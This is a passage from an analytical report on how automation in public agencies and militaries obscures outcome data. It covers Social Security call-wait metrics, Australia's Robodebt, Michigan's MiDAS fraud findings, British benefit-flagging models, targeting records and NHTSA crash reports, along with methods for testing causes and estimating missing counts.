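The audit did not cover calls made directly to local offices, where the change was sharper. Software served none of those callers in the 2024 period and 5.7 million in the 2026 period, about a third of the total. Between the two periods, the number served by employees fell by 20%.

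The agency counts callers as served by software if they got a response and did not go on to an employee, so the count would apparently include callers who heard an irrelevant answer and gave up. Another 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system between May and September 2025 before getting any response, and the agency counts those calls as abandoned.

The agency could learn more from records it probably already has. It could compare the share of callers who ring back within a week after speaking to the software with the share who do so after speaking to an employee. People call again for many reasons, but if callers with the same kind of question rang back far more often after speaking to the software, the agency would have good reason to check what the software had told them.

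### How the agency counts a two-hour wait as zero

Callers who want to speak to an employee can hold or, if the agency expects a wait of more than five minutes, accept a callback. In fiscal 2025, 9.3 million callers held until an employee answered. They waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. Another 23.8 million received a callback after an average of 108.6 minutes.

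The agency's main published measure is the average speed of answer. It counts anyone who accepts the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Whether the callbacks count as zero or at their real length makes a large difference:

callbacks as zero: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = about 17 minutes

callbacks at full length: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 108.6) ÷ 33.1 = about 95 minutes

The first result is close to the 15 minutes the agency reported for the year. The small difference may come from people who accepted a callback and never got one, since they would add more zeros to the average. The audit gives the two kinds of wait separately, without a combined average. The New Republic's *Trump Team Changed a Report to Hide How Bad DOGE Made Things* says the Washington Post found that an earlier draft included a total wait.

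Neither average includes the roughly 25 million calls that ended without service. Some of those callers hung up, and some got a busy signal. Others had accepted a callback that employees hadn't made by the end of the day, when the agency cancels outstanding requests.

The Social Security Administration has a reasonable case for treating callbacks differently, because someone waiting for one can get on with the day. It defines its measure as time spent actively waiting on hold, and the auditors, who recalculated the published figures from the platform's data, found them accurate. But the figure misleads people who read it as the time it takes to reach an employee. The agency encouraged that reading in its press release on the audit, which described a fall in this measure from 30 minutes to 7 as a fall in "the average wait time".

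The auditors also concluded that service had improved, and the less flattering measures support them:

| Average minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Hold time for callers who declined a callback | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

Part of the improvement came from extra staff. In July 2025 the agency began assigning about 1,000 local-office employees a day to the national line, and the published average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month. The auditors did not examine how this affected service in the local offices. Critics quoted in ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026) argue that such shifts move the delays elsewhere.

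The speed of answer is also one of the agency's priority targets, and the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* sets goals of 6 minutes for fiscal 2026 and 3 minutes for 2027. An agency can move closer to such a target by handling more calls through callbacks, without answering anyone sooner. In fiscal 2025, 72% of the people who reached an employee did so through a callback. If that share rose to 90% and both kinds of wait stayed the same, the formula above would put the speed of answer at about 6 minutes instead of 17, while the average time to reach an employee would rise from 95 minutes to 104.

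The agency has since reported much lower figures. *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) gives an average of 5.6 minutes for the year, and the Social Security Administration (2026) reported 0.6 minutes for July. Callbacks alone are unlikely to explain the drop, because the share of calls answered on the national line also rose from 48% to 75% between the 2025 and 2026 periods, according to the table sent to Senator Collins. But measuring how long people now wait for an employee also requires the callback time.

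### The figures that disappeared from the website

The Social Security Administration published the callback time until June 2025. Kornfield and Natanson (2025) reported its removal in the Washington Post article *Social Security stops reporting call wait times and other metrics*, and the audit lists what the agency published each month.

| 2025 | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| Start of June | Nine charts, four annual figures and four live ones, including the current waits on hold and for a callback |
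| 6 June | A notice that the page was under maintenance |
| By 20 June | A new page with the speed of answer, the total served, and the number and share of calls handled by automation |
| July | The same figures, plus how many calls employees answered within given times |
| August | Calls handled by employees and the speed of answer, with five charts comparing earlier years |

The audit places the removal under July, but its July list closely resembles the page that Kornfield and Natanson saw in June. The audit's June entry probably describes the page before the agency took it down.

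The agency also removed pages on how long it took to process benefit claims and to decide appeals against refused disability claims. Some historical claims data remained available elsewhere on its website.

The agency gave two explanations. A spokesperson told the Post that it was updating its metrics to reflect people's real experiences and to highlight the fastest ways to get service. Nextgov reports that Commissioner Frank Bisignano told lawmakers the agency had changed them to avoid discouraging people from calling. A posted wait of two hours might well put off someone who needs help, but the live figures had also let people choose to call on another day.

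In this case the agency stopped publishing its callback times but kept recording them. The auditors could still obtain the figure for every month of the year, so the agency could restore it to its website without collecting new data.

### Fifty-one calls from the Senate

While the agency was replacing the page, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office tested the line. On six days between 12 and 20 June 2025, her staff called about once an hour from 9 a.m. and stayed on hold instead of taking a callback. They logged 51 calls. Employees answered 19, after an average of 102 minutes. The agency's system dropped 23, and staff gave up on the other nine after waiting between 45 minutes and three hours.

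The log also shows that employees answered none of the 22 calls that staff placed at 2 p.m. or later. A monthly average would not show this pattern. It might reflect one bad week, but the agency could easily check it against its own data.

The senator's office contrasted its estimate of 102 minutes, based on 19 answered calls over six days, with the 12 minutes the agency had claimed. Auditors later found that callers who declined a callback in June spent an average of 64.5 minutes on hold, while the published speed of answer for that month was 13.3 minutes. The office's estimate was too high for the month as a whole, which is unsurprising for such a small sample. But it was closer than the published figure to what callers on hold experienced, and her staff obtained it without access to the agency's records.

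Test calls can measure waiting times because the tester has to wait. They are less useful for learning whether an agency has demanded money from people who don't owe it, because that depends on each person's pay and benefit history.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Between 2015 and 2020, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used tax data to demand repayments from people who had received welfare benefits. Benefits depend on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's data gave income for longer periods, usually a year. The scheme spread that income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

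Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office's data show A$26,000 for the year. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which the student earned nothing, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Staff had seldom used averaging before Robodebt. When they did, they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a digest of the later public inquiry. Under Robodebt, people were asked to confirm or correct the tax office's figure, and the system used averaging when they didn't supply fortnightly details. Correcting the figure could mean finding payslips from a job that had ended years earlier.

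Robodebt changed the records as well as the burden of proof. When officials obtained payslips before raising a debt, the file contained the evidence needed to check whether the debt was real. Under Robodebt, the file of someone who did not respond could contain only an income average. In a 2015 pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond, far more than the government had assumed when it budgeted for the scheme.

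Before the launch, the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, tested averaging and found in 2014 that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had also advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials nevertheless told the cabinet that the plan would not change how the government assessed income.

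### What the department counted

The department tracked its progress towards the savings the government had promised, and it counted its letters and the debts that followed. About 80% of the reviews it began with a letter between July and December 2016 ended in a debt. Critics took this to mean that 20% of the letters were wrong. The department objected that a letter only asked for information and so couldn't be an error.

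Both sides were arguing about the 80% figure, which could not show how many debts were wrong because it included debts that the department had calculated by averaging. If the software wrongly suspected someone who then did not reply, and the department raised an averaged debt, the case counted as a success. The system's output was therefore treated as the correct answer, as it was when the benefits office tested its software against files the software had shaped.

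The department did not keep an ongoing count of wrong debts, although the 2014 test showed that it could have. It would have had to draw a random sample of averaged debts each month, get the payslips from employers and recalculate the debts.

It also did not establish how much hardship the scheme caused. The Royal Commission into the scheme knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for alleged debts. The summary says individual deaths may have led to internal reviews, but they never led to a wider review of whether the debts were lawful or accurate. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor.

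One of these reviews, into the case of Rhys Cauzzo, looked mainly at whether staff had followed procedure, and the commission called it superficial. The department had learned in September 2015 that Cauzzo had depression and had reported suicidal thoughts, but it had not marked him as vulnerable on his file. The review should have noticed this. Markers could also expire automatically, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended removing any feature that allowed this. Without reliable markers, the department could not easily count the vulnerable people it was pursuing, let alone find out what happened to them.

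The government defended the scheme throughout 2017. Officials described averaging as a last resort and a longstanding practice, and told staff that the department had not changed how it calculated debts, a statement the commission judged false. The minister made changes to the scheme, including a manual step before the software calculated a debt by averaging. The commission accepted that he partly meant to improve the scheme, but found that he also wanted to avoid scrutiny of averaging itself.

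### Rulings that only the losing side could make public

People inside and outside the department reported the errors early. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. So many people complained that the department's complaints system came under strain. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, opened an inquiry, but officials from the two departments did not disclose the legal advice from 2014.

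The most reliable evidence came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where people could challenge their debts. Its members examined the facts of each case, and the department was a party to every one. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports 431 cases from 2016 onwards in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt was accurate because the department had used averaging. The tribunal accepted averaging in another 114, but the commission found that these decisions hadn't considered the relevant law. A minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gave a slightly lower count of adverse rulings, 424.

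The public did not see these rulings because the tribunal's first tier held its hearings in private and did not publish its welfare decisions. A case became public if somebody appealed to the second tier. People who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department, which had lost, did not appeal either. It accepted the result for the individual and kept using averaging for everyone else.

Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that Robodebt debts were unlawful. None of the rulings became public through an appeal. Carney's term ended that September, and he published his criticism in a law journal the next year. His article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice. In August 2018 the department received draft advice that averaging was not permitted, but it never had the advice finalized.

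The commission found that the lack of appeals had shielded the Department of Social Services from bad publicity. This finding establishes the effect of not appealing more firmly than the motive. An agency can have ordinary reasons not to appeal, such as the cost of a hearing over a small debt, but it is hard to think of a good reason to accept hundreds of defeats on the same point without appealing or changing the practice. The commission didn't find enough evidence that the government had ended Carney's appointment to prevent scrutiny.

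The manager of the department's appeals branch gave another reason why the rulings had so little effect. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), she told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person per year, which sounds manageable even for people with other work. Staff could also have found every ruling on averaging with one search, without reading all the decisions, if they had marked each appeal with the method used to calculate the debt.

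To address both failures, the commission recommended that the department's successor have a system for identifying important rulings and bringing them to senior officials, and that the tribunal's successor publish first-tier welfare decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. The second reform is more robust because it doesn't depend on the agency's willingness to look for such rulings.

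Litigation that the government could not keep private finally ended the scheme. The government closed it in 2020, after a Federal Court ruling and while a class action was under way. The government repaid about A$746 million to 381,000 people and wrote off about A$1.75 billion in debts, according to IPAA Queensland's *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). In September 2025 it agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

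The first sum is what people had paid and the second was negotiated, so neither measures how much harm the scheme did. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) reported in March on the conduct of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but its task did not include re-examining the whole scheme.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, rather than of owing money as in Robodebt. MiDAS compared what unemployed people had reported with what employers had reported. It sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over three months, which is the same mistake as Robodebt's but over a shorter period.

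When the records didn't match, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If no reply came within about ten days, the software could find the person guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. The state then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

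The agency counted fraud findings and the money it collected, but it did not regularly check whether the people it accused had committed fraud. Many of them learned of the accusation only when the state seized their money, after the deadline for an appeal had passed. Lawyers for unemployed people noticed the pattern in their clients' cases, and a group of claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in 2015. That year, the agency stopped relying on the software alone to decide cases.

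Under pressure from the courts and from politicians, the agency then re-examined its decisions. This produced what Australia never had, a count of wrong findings with a denominator:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Re-examined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 of the 62,784 findings, or 70%, were wrong. The error rate was 44% for findings that involved a person, about half the rate for those that did not. Human involvement may not explain the difference, because the two groups may have differed from the start, for instance if employees mostly handled cases in which the accused person had replied. An error rate of 44% is also far too high for the findings that involved a person to be considered reliable.

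The agency took two years to recheck everything. A random sample of 400 findings would have put the error rate at 70%, give or take about five percentage points, and the agency could have drawn it within weeks of the launch. The recheck identified who had been wrongly accused but showed little about what happened to them, such as whether they lost a home after the state took their wages. Michigan repaid about $21 million, and in 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

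### British models that flag claims for review

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses software to choose which claims its staff and local councils should check. A person then decides whether to change the payment. This produces better records than Robodebt or MiDAS did, because each flag leads to a review with a result.

One model scores existing claims for housing benefit, and councils review those with the highest scores. In a pilot, 64% of these claims involved a wrong payment. In use, the share was between 34% and 37% in each of the three years to 2023, according to figures that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained and the Guardian published in June 2024. About 200,000 people went through a review that found nothing to correct. A pilot can overstate a system's performance by this much, and the public could learn this only because councils recorded the reviews that found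 nothing.

A model can be useful even if many of the claims it flags contain no error. If random checks found errors in 15% of claims and reviews of flagged claims found them in 35%, the model would still save a good deal of work. The department's random checks for its national estimates of fraud and error could supply such a baseline. Review results omit the burden on claimants, who have to find documents and may fear losing their rent money. An agency could record how long each review took and whether the person stopped claiming before it ended.

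Another model flags requests for advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes. In February 2024 the department compared how the model treated different groups and found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and the Guardian reported it that December. The released version concealed which groups the model flagged more often.

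The department said that it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a member of staff always makes the final decision. That could stop someone from wrongly losing the advance, but it doesn't answer the concern about delay, since people ask for an advance when they can't wait. The department could address this by publishing how long flagged and unflagged people in each group wait.

The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. Britain's National Audit Office had already reported that the department's ability to test for unfair effects was limited, partly because many claimants skip optional questions about themselves. Without the answers, the department doesn't know how many claimants belong to each ethnic group, so it can't calculate rates for each group. Making the questions compulsory would fill the gap but might frighten people who already distrust the department. A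 voluntary survey of a random sample, held by a body that doesn't decide claims, would be less intrusive.

A law passed at the end of 2025 will add another source of flags. It lets the department require banks to identify accounts that suggest a claimant has broken the rules, for example by having too much in savings. As with the housing benefit model, the public will need to know how many of these flags lead to no change.

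### Why few appeals do not show few errors

Agencies accused of making mistakes often reply that few people appeal. The reply can be true and still say little about errors, because several things have to happen before a wrong decision becomes a successful appeal:

successful appeals = wrong decisions × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Robodebt shows how few of the people affected can end up with a tribunal ruling. Tribunals made 545 rulings on averaging, about one for every 700 of the 381,000 people whom the government later repaid. The department lost 431 of them. Those losses would give an error rate of 0.1% if divided by the number of people repaid, but 79% if divided by the number of rulings.

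Neither figure is an estimate of the true rate, since the people who appealed may have had unusually strong cases. The appeals are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.1%, if every debt that nobody appealed was correct, to nearly 100%, if all of those debts were wrong. A bank's records are similarly consistent with almost any number of mistaken refusals. The department's test in 2014, which did not depend on anyone appealing, had found a difference in over 95% of cases. Some averaged debts were merely too large or too small, so this result doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing.

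How many people appeal depends heavily on what they stand to gain and who will help them. Americans refused Social Security disability benefits can hire a representative who takes a share of the back payments if they win. The agency decided 2.36 million first claims in fiscal 2025 and received about 648,000 requests to reconsider a refusal. It usually refuses about six in ten first claims, which would be about 1.4 million that year, or nearly one request for every two refusals. The comparison is rough because some requests concern refusals from the year before. In Australia, a person who overturned a debt of a few thousand dollars received no award that could be used to pay a lawyer.

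Appeals may reveal errors late, even when a tribunal hears many of them. In fiscal 2025, Social Security took an average of 226 days to decide a first disability claim, 241 to reconsider it and 284 to decide the case after a hearing request. Someone who went through all three stages would wait about two years. If the agency today introduced software that made first decisions worse, hearings would mostly reveal the problem in 2028 or later. The agency plans more automation, including AI that helps to draft decisions, though its performance report doesn't suggest that software will refuse claims by itself.

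The agency's routine accuracy measures don't fill this gap. The three accuracy targets in the performance report all concern overpayments, which the government has a reason to look for because they cost it money. A person wrongly refused a benefit receives no payment, so a check of payment accuracy will never select that person's case.

Appeals are most useful for discovering what kind of mistake a system makes. Each ruling explains what went wrong in one case, and a few rulings that identify the same mistake should be enough to prompt a search for other cases. The appeal file therefore needs to show whether software was used in the decision and what it contributed. Agencies should also record the cases they correct before a hearing. Otherwise an agency could keep the number of appeals it loses low by conceding to anyone who complains persistently.

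To learn how common a mistake is, an agency has to look at people who did not appeal. It can run a blind second review of randomly chosen refusals or debts. Unlike a bank that has turned down a borrower, a welfare agency can often establish the right answer afterwards, because the answer depends mostly on facts such as past earnings and rent. These facts become harder to recover the longer the agency waits. Under Robodebt, people were asked for payslips from years earlier, and many no longer had them.

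## Testing whether automation caused the loss of data

Robodebt files stopped containing payslips because the scheme no longer required staff to obtain them before raising a debt. Few losses of data have such a clear cause. If a record disappears in the year an institution buys software, the cause may be the software, or it may be a war, a new government or a smaller budget in the same year. Investigators can distinguish these explanations by examining timing, mechanism, a comparison unit, other causes and whether the records return.

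### Timing and mechanism

Timing is the easiest test, because it requires only the date when the system came into use and the date when the record stopped or shrank. If the loss came first, the system probably didn't cause it, unless the institution was already preparing for the system, for instance by letting clerks go. If the system came first, it may have caused the loss, but so may anything else that happened around then. Many systems also lack a clear starting date. The Pentagon spread Maven through its commands over several years, so a great many unrelated changes came after its first use.

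A mechanism is the chain of steps by which the system led to the missing record. For example, Social Security's software moved callers to a channel that had no survey. A mechanism also implies predictions that can turn out false. If staff stopped checking decisions because software gave them too many, checks should have become rarer as the caseload grew, and overloaded units without software should have stopped checking too.

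### Comparing a unit that automated with one that did not

Suppose two offices of a benefits agency handle similar claims, and only one of them automates. The agency counts how many reports of harm each office records per 1,000 decisions. The figures are invented:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated office | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| Other office | 38 | 30 | −8 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −17 |

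Something reduced reports in both offices, perhaps a longer complaint form. If it lowered reporting by 8 points in the automated office too, the other 17 points of that office's 25-point drop remain to be explained.

This calculation assumes that, without the software, reports would have fallen by the same amount in both offices. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but the assumption is more believable if reports in the two offices had risen and fallen together for a long time before. An investigator also has to choose whether to measure the fall in points or percentages. Reports in the other office fell by 21%, and an equal percentage fall in the automated office would leave 16.6 points unexplained, nearly the same as the calculation in points. But if reports in the other office had gone from 80 to 63, the calculation in points would leave 8 points unexplained and the one in percentages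 would leave 16.5.

The 17 points could also be due to chance if the offices made few decisions. With 1,000 decisions per office in each period, the 95% interval would run from about −5 to 39, which includes zero. With 10,000, it would run from about 10 to 24.

Even a reliable difference of 17 points doesn't prove that the software suppressed reports. The automated office may also have changed managers or lost staff. It may have sent its difficult cases to the other office, which would raise reports there and exaggerate the difference. Or the software may have made fewer harmful decisions. To check this, reviewers could examine a random sample of the automated office's decisions from before and after automation. If they found 80 harmful decisions per 1,000 in both periods, the recording rate fell from 50% to 19%.

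### Other causes, and whether the records return

Policy, budget cuts and secrecy usually leave different traces. A policy change leaves a dated order or memo. A budget cut tends to also affect work that involves no software. An auditor with legal powers can still obtain a record that an institution is keeping secret. For example, Social Security's auditors obtained the callback times that the agency had taken off its website.

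High volume is harder to classify because automation can produce it. A benefits office that receives ten times as many claims in a recession may stop checking its decisions whatever tools it uses. But if software allowed an army to strike ten times as many targets, the volume is part of how automation caused the loss of data. The investigator has to ask whether the institution could have reached that volume without the system.

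Automation and the loss of data can also share a cause. Leaders who value speed may both buy software and dismiss the people who review decisions, without either step causing the other.

The remaining test is whether the records return when the institution withdraws the system or a rule changes. If they return after the system is withdrawn and nothing else has changed, the system probably caused the loss. If they don't return, the test is inconclusive, because the people who kept the records may have left. If they return while the system is still running, as the first drafts of police reports did when California required them, the loss was avoidable even with automation.

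### The tests applied to armies, police forces and welfare agencies

| Missing record | Timing and mechanism | Comparison | Other causes | Did it return? | Automation's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza: deaths after strikes on junior suspects | Same weeks; too many targets to follow up | Army kept checks for senior targets | Looser rules, intense war, target's rank | Unknown | Probably contributed |
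| US military: civilian harm staff and database | AI use was growing; no known mechanism | None | Leaders' policy choice | Restart proposed | No evidence of any |
| US strikes: whether AI was used | Maven made the record necessary | None | Investigators' forms stayed the same | No sign of it | Created the need |
| Police reports: the AI's draft | Software discarded it | None | Axon wanted to spare customers disclosure | Yes, under California law | Created the need |
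| Facial recognition: searches in case files | Officers left them out | None | Police secrecy | Sometimes, after a court case | Created the need |
| Gunshot alerts: what officers found | Earlier rate of blanks unknown | Residents' calls could serve | Officers' habits | Not tested | Unknown |
| Social Security: callers' views | Software took calls that had no survey | Employees' callers still get it | Agency's choice of whom to survey | No | Direct cause |
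| Social Security: published callback times | Same year; no known mechanism | None | Leaders' choice | Auditors obtained them | No evidence of any |
| Robodebt: proof of fortnightly pay | Averages replaced payslips at launch | Earlier reviews by staff | Savings targets | Unknown | Direct cause, with the new rule |
| Michigan: checks on fraud findings | No earlier checks known | Staff's findings went unchecked too | Agency measured money collected | Yes, under court pressure | Unclear |

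The evidence that automation caused the loss of data is strongest for the Social Security survey and Robodebt, but in both cases the agency could have automated and kept the data. Three of the other records had no equivalent before automation, so the question is why nobody created them when automation began.

The Gaza accounts come closest to a natural experiment. Officers in the same army, during the same weeks, kept the full assessment for senior commanders but dropped it for junior suspects whom Lavender had marked. A general lack of access to the ground, or anything else that would have affected every strike equally, is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. But the two groups also differed in rank, which alone gave the army a reason to check on commanders. An investigator would need files on junior suspects whom analysts found without software. If the army skipped the assessment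 for them too, their rank or their number would explain the loss of data better than Lavender does.

The army also changed its policy before it approved general use of Lavender's lists. Kingsley (2024), in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, reported for The New York Times that the military leadership issued new orders at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, allowing officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to Abraham's sources, the approval came about two weeks later, so it can't have caused the looser rules. But the rules alone don't explain how the army got tens of thousands of names. Most plausibly, the policy created the demand for junior targets and software helped to meet it, leaving more strikes than the army was willing to check.

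The Israeli military disputes that Lavender selects targets. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", according to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). If so, comparing senior and junior targets reveals little about automation. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the reports without access to the army's systems.

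The Pentagon cut its civilian harm staff while its use of AI was growing, but the cuts were a policy choice separate from that growth. The people who proposed them cited redundancy and priorities.

### Undercounts that predate AI

Militaries were missing civilian deaths long before they used AI to find targets. In December 2021, Azmat Khan of The New York Times published an analysis (available on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page) of the Pentagon's confidential casualty files. Through requests and lawsuits, the newspaper had obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria, covering strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. Most of these strikes came before the Pentagon began Project Maven, its AI program, in 2017.

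The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning that its strike had more likely than not harmed civilians. It often rejected reports because its log showed no strike at that time and place, or because video showed no bodies in the rubble, though the footage was often too short to tell. Officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Their work there and in Afghanistan uncovered hundreds of deaths missing from the official counts. The count for the campaign in Iraq and Syria was 1,417.

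Some records were wrong rather than missing. After bombing the Syrian village of Tokhar in 2016, US forces reported killing 85 fighters. They had hit houses where families were sheltering, killing more than 120 villagers. A Central Command spokesman said the military investigates every credible case and tries to learn from its mistakes.

For the strikes planned well in advance, software usually estimated how many civilians would die. But the military approved the great majority of strikes within minutes or hours, often after someone had looked at a video feed. The undercount came mostly from short footage, few interviews, and commands that investigated their own strikes. Anyone who attributes a low count in a recent war to AI therefore has to show that the recording rate fell below the already poor rate for these strikes.

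Governments can also end a record by executive order. In 2016 President Barack Obama ordered intelligence officials to publish a yearly summary of US strikes on terrorist targets outside war zones, with estimates of the fighters and civilians killed. President Donald Trump revoked that requirement on 6 March 2019 in *Executive Order 13862* (Federal Register, 2019). The order cited a separate report on civilian casualties that the Pentagon must send to Congress each year, and the White House told Congress that it had taken such later requirements into account.

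The two reports did not cover the same strikes. The Pentagon's report covers only military operations, so the revocation removed drone strikes by the CIA and other agencies from public reporting (Fortune, 2019). The advocacy group Human Rights First objected that Congress's requirements left out critical information. The CIA may still keep its own figures, but a president ended the public reporting by signing an order, and neither the order nor the letter to Congress gives automation as a reason.

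### Why known cases cannot show how often this happens

Journalists, auditors and courts drew attention to most of these cases because data were missing. Ten such cases cannot show whether automation causes one percent of institutions to lose their outcome data or fifty percent. The list would omit any institution that lost its records so completely that nobody noticed, and institutions whose records improved would rarely make the news.

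Research on self-driving cars shows that publicised cases can be a poor guide to the total. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 press-reported incidents from the AI Incident Database with the collision reports that California requires from companies. The correlation between the monthly counts never exceeded 0.2, even after allowing for delays in press coverage, and could be due to chance. The trend in the mandatory reports changed five times, and the press-based series reflected only two of those changes.

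To estimate how often automation causes institutions to lose data, a researcher would have to start from a list of deployments, such as a government's register of its AI systems. The researcher could draw a random sample from the list and apply the before-and-after check to each sampled system, whether or not anyone has complained about it.

### Crash reports that automation added

Automated vehicles are the clearest example of automation adding outcome data. Before 2021, some manufacturers sent the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) quarterly reports on certain deaths and injuries, but only when someone had alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify which vehicles had automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

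In June 2021 the agency ordered named companies to report crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in some conditions, and driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a person stays responsible.

NHTSA's first release, in 2022, contained 130 crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, one of which caused serious injuries. By January 2026, Wiacek (2026) had 1,493 such crashes to analyse in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*. The agency now expects about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. It says in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that reports on driver assistance have informed many investigations.

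The reports have also shown that driver assistance was in use in some crashes where local accounts didn't mention it. By October 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, from the trade site Electrek, had matched federal reports to nine fatal crashes that police and newspapers had treated as ordinary accidents. In Moraine, Ohio, the press reported that "a sedan" had killed a motorcyclist, while the federal report identified a Tesla with driver assistance engaged. That doesn't establish that the software caused the death, but it gives an investigator a reason to check whether it did.

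Many cars transmit crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately. If a car sends little data, its manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* therefore warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone. A severe crash can also destroy the transmitter, as Senator Markey's office (2026) pointed out in a letter to the agency. Companies must still report such a crash if they learn of it from the news or a lawsuit.

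The public sees less of the crash data than NHTSA does because companies may ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Electrek found that Tesla had blacked out the account in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none.

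In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 accounts of crashes involving its automated driving system, Electrek reported. They showed that a remote human operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla could release the accounts without withdrawing the system, so the public had lacked them because Tesla kept them secret, not because the driving was automated.

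NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) narrowed the reporting rules from June 2025. Companies no longer have to report:

- a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed towing
- a minor crash in which another vehicle hit an automated one and caused damage of $1,000 or less
- a month in which they learned of no new crashes or new information

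NHTSA says that reports of minor damage seldom helped its investigations, and that its changes cut companies' work from an estimated 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. This is a reasonable case for dropping reports of minor damage. It is a weaker case for dropping the monthly statements, because without them a company that had no crashes can't be distinguished from one that failed to report them. The agency does compare the reports with police records, news and complaints. In September 2025 it questioned Tesla about more than 100 reports that may have arrived late, some of them months after the crash, and about customers' claims that Tesla may never have reported (NHTSA, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). A fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect the new rules rather than safer cars.

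The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports, explaining that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies. Mengesha and colleagues had to use mileage figures from an industry association, which put the total for automated vehicles at 145 million miles by May 2025.

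Even with mileage data, an analyst can't directly compare these crashes with those of human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, discarded a quarter of the records it examined because the vehicle was under manual control, was off public roads or hadn't crashed. It told the agency that it judged 78% of the rest milder than the crashes people normally report to the police (IIHS, 2026). That leaves about one comparable record in six. Comparing the raw total with police-reported crashes would therefore make automated vehicles look roughly six times as dangerous as using only the comparable records would. The 2025 damage threshold may have reduced the distortion, but the institute said it was unclear whether the new reports match police data.

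## Estimating harm when the counts are missing

Analysts of self-driving cars can at least argue over which crash reports to compare. Someone investigating a benefits agency or an army may have no usable count at all and has to estimate the harm. It makes sense to start with the methods that need the fewest assumptions:

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
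| Random audit | A full list of decisions, and their files | Reviewers can recognise a wrong decision from the file | Missing files, or known errors that aren't on the list |
| Outside tests | Access to the service as a customer | The institution treats testers like anyone else | Real users get worse results than testers |
| Two counts side by side | Totals from two bodies with separate sources | Both cover the same people and period | One count leaves out people whom the other includes |
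| Capture–recapture | Two or more lists of names | Being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on another | Plausible models give very different totals |
| Household survey or death register | Access to the population, or ID numbers | The people reached resemble those not reached | Results differ widely between interviewers |

### Auditing a random sample of past decisions

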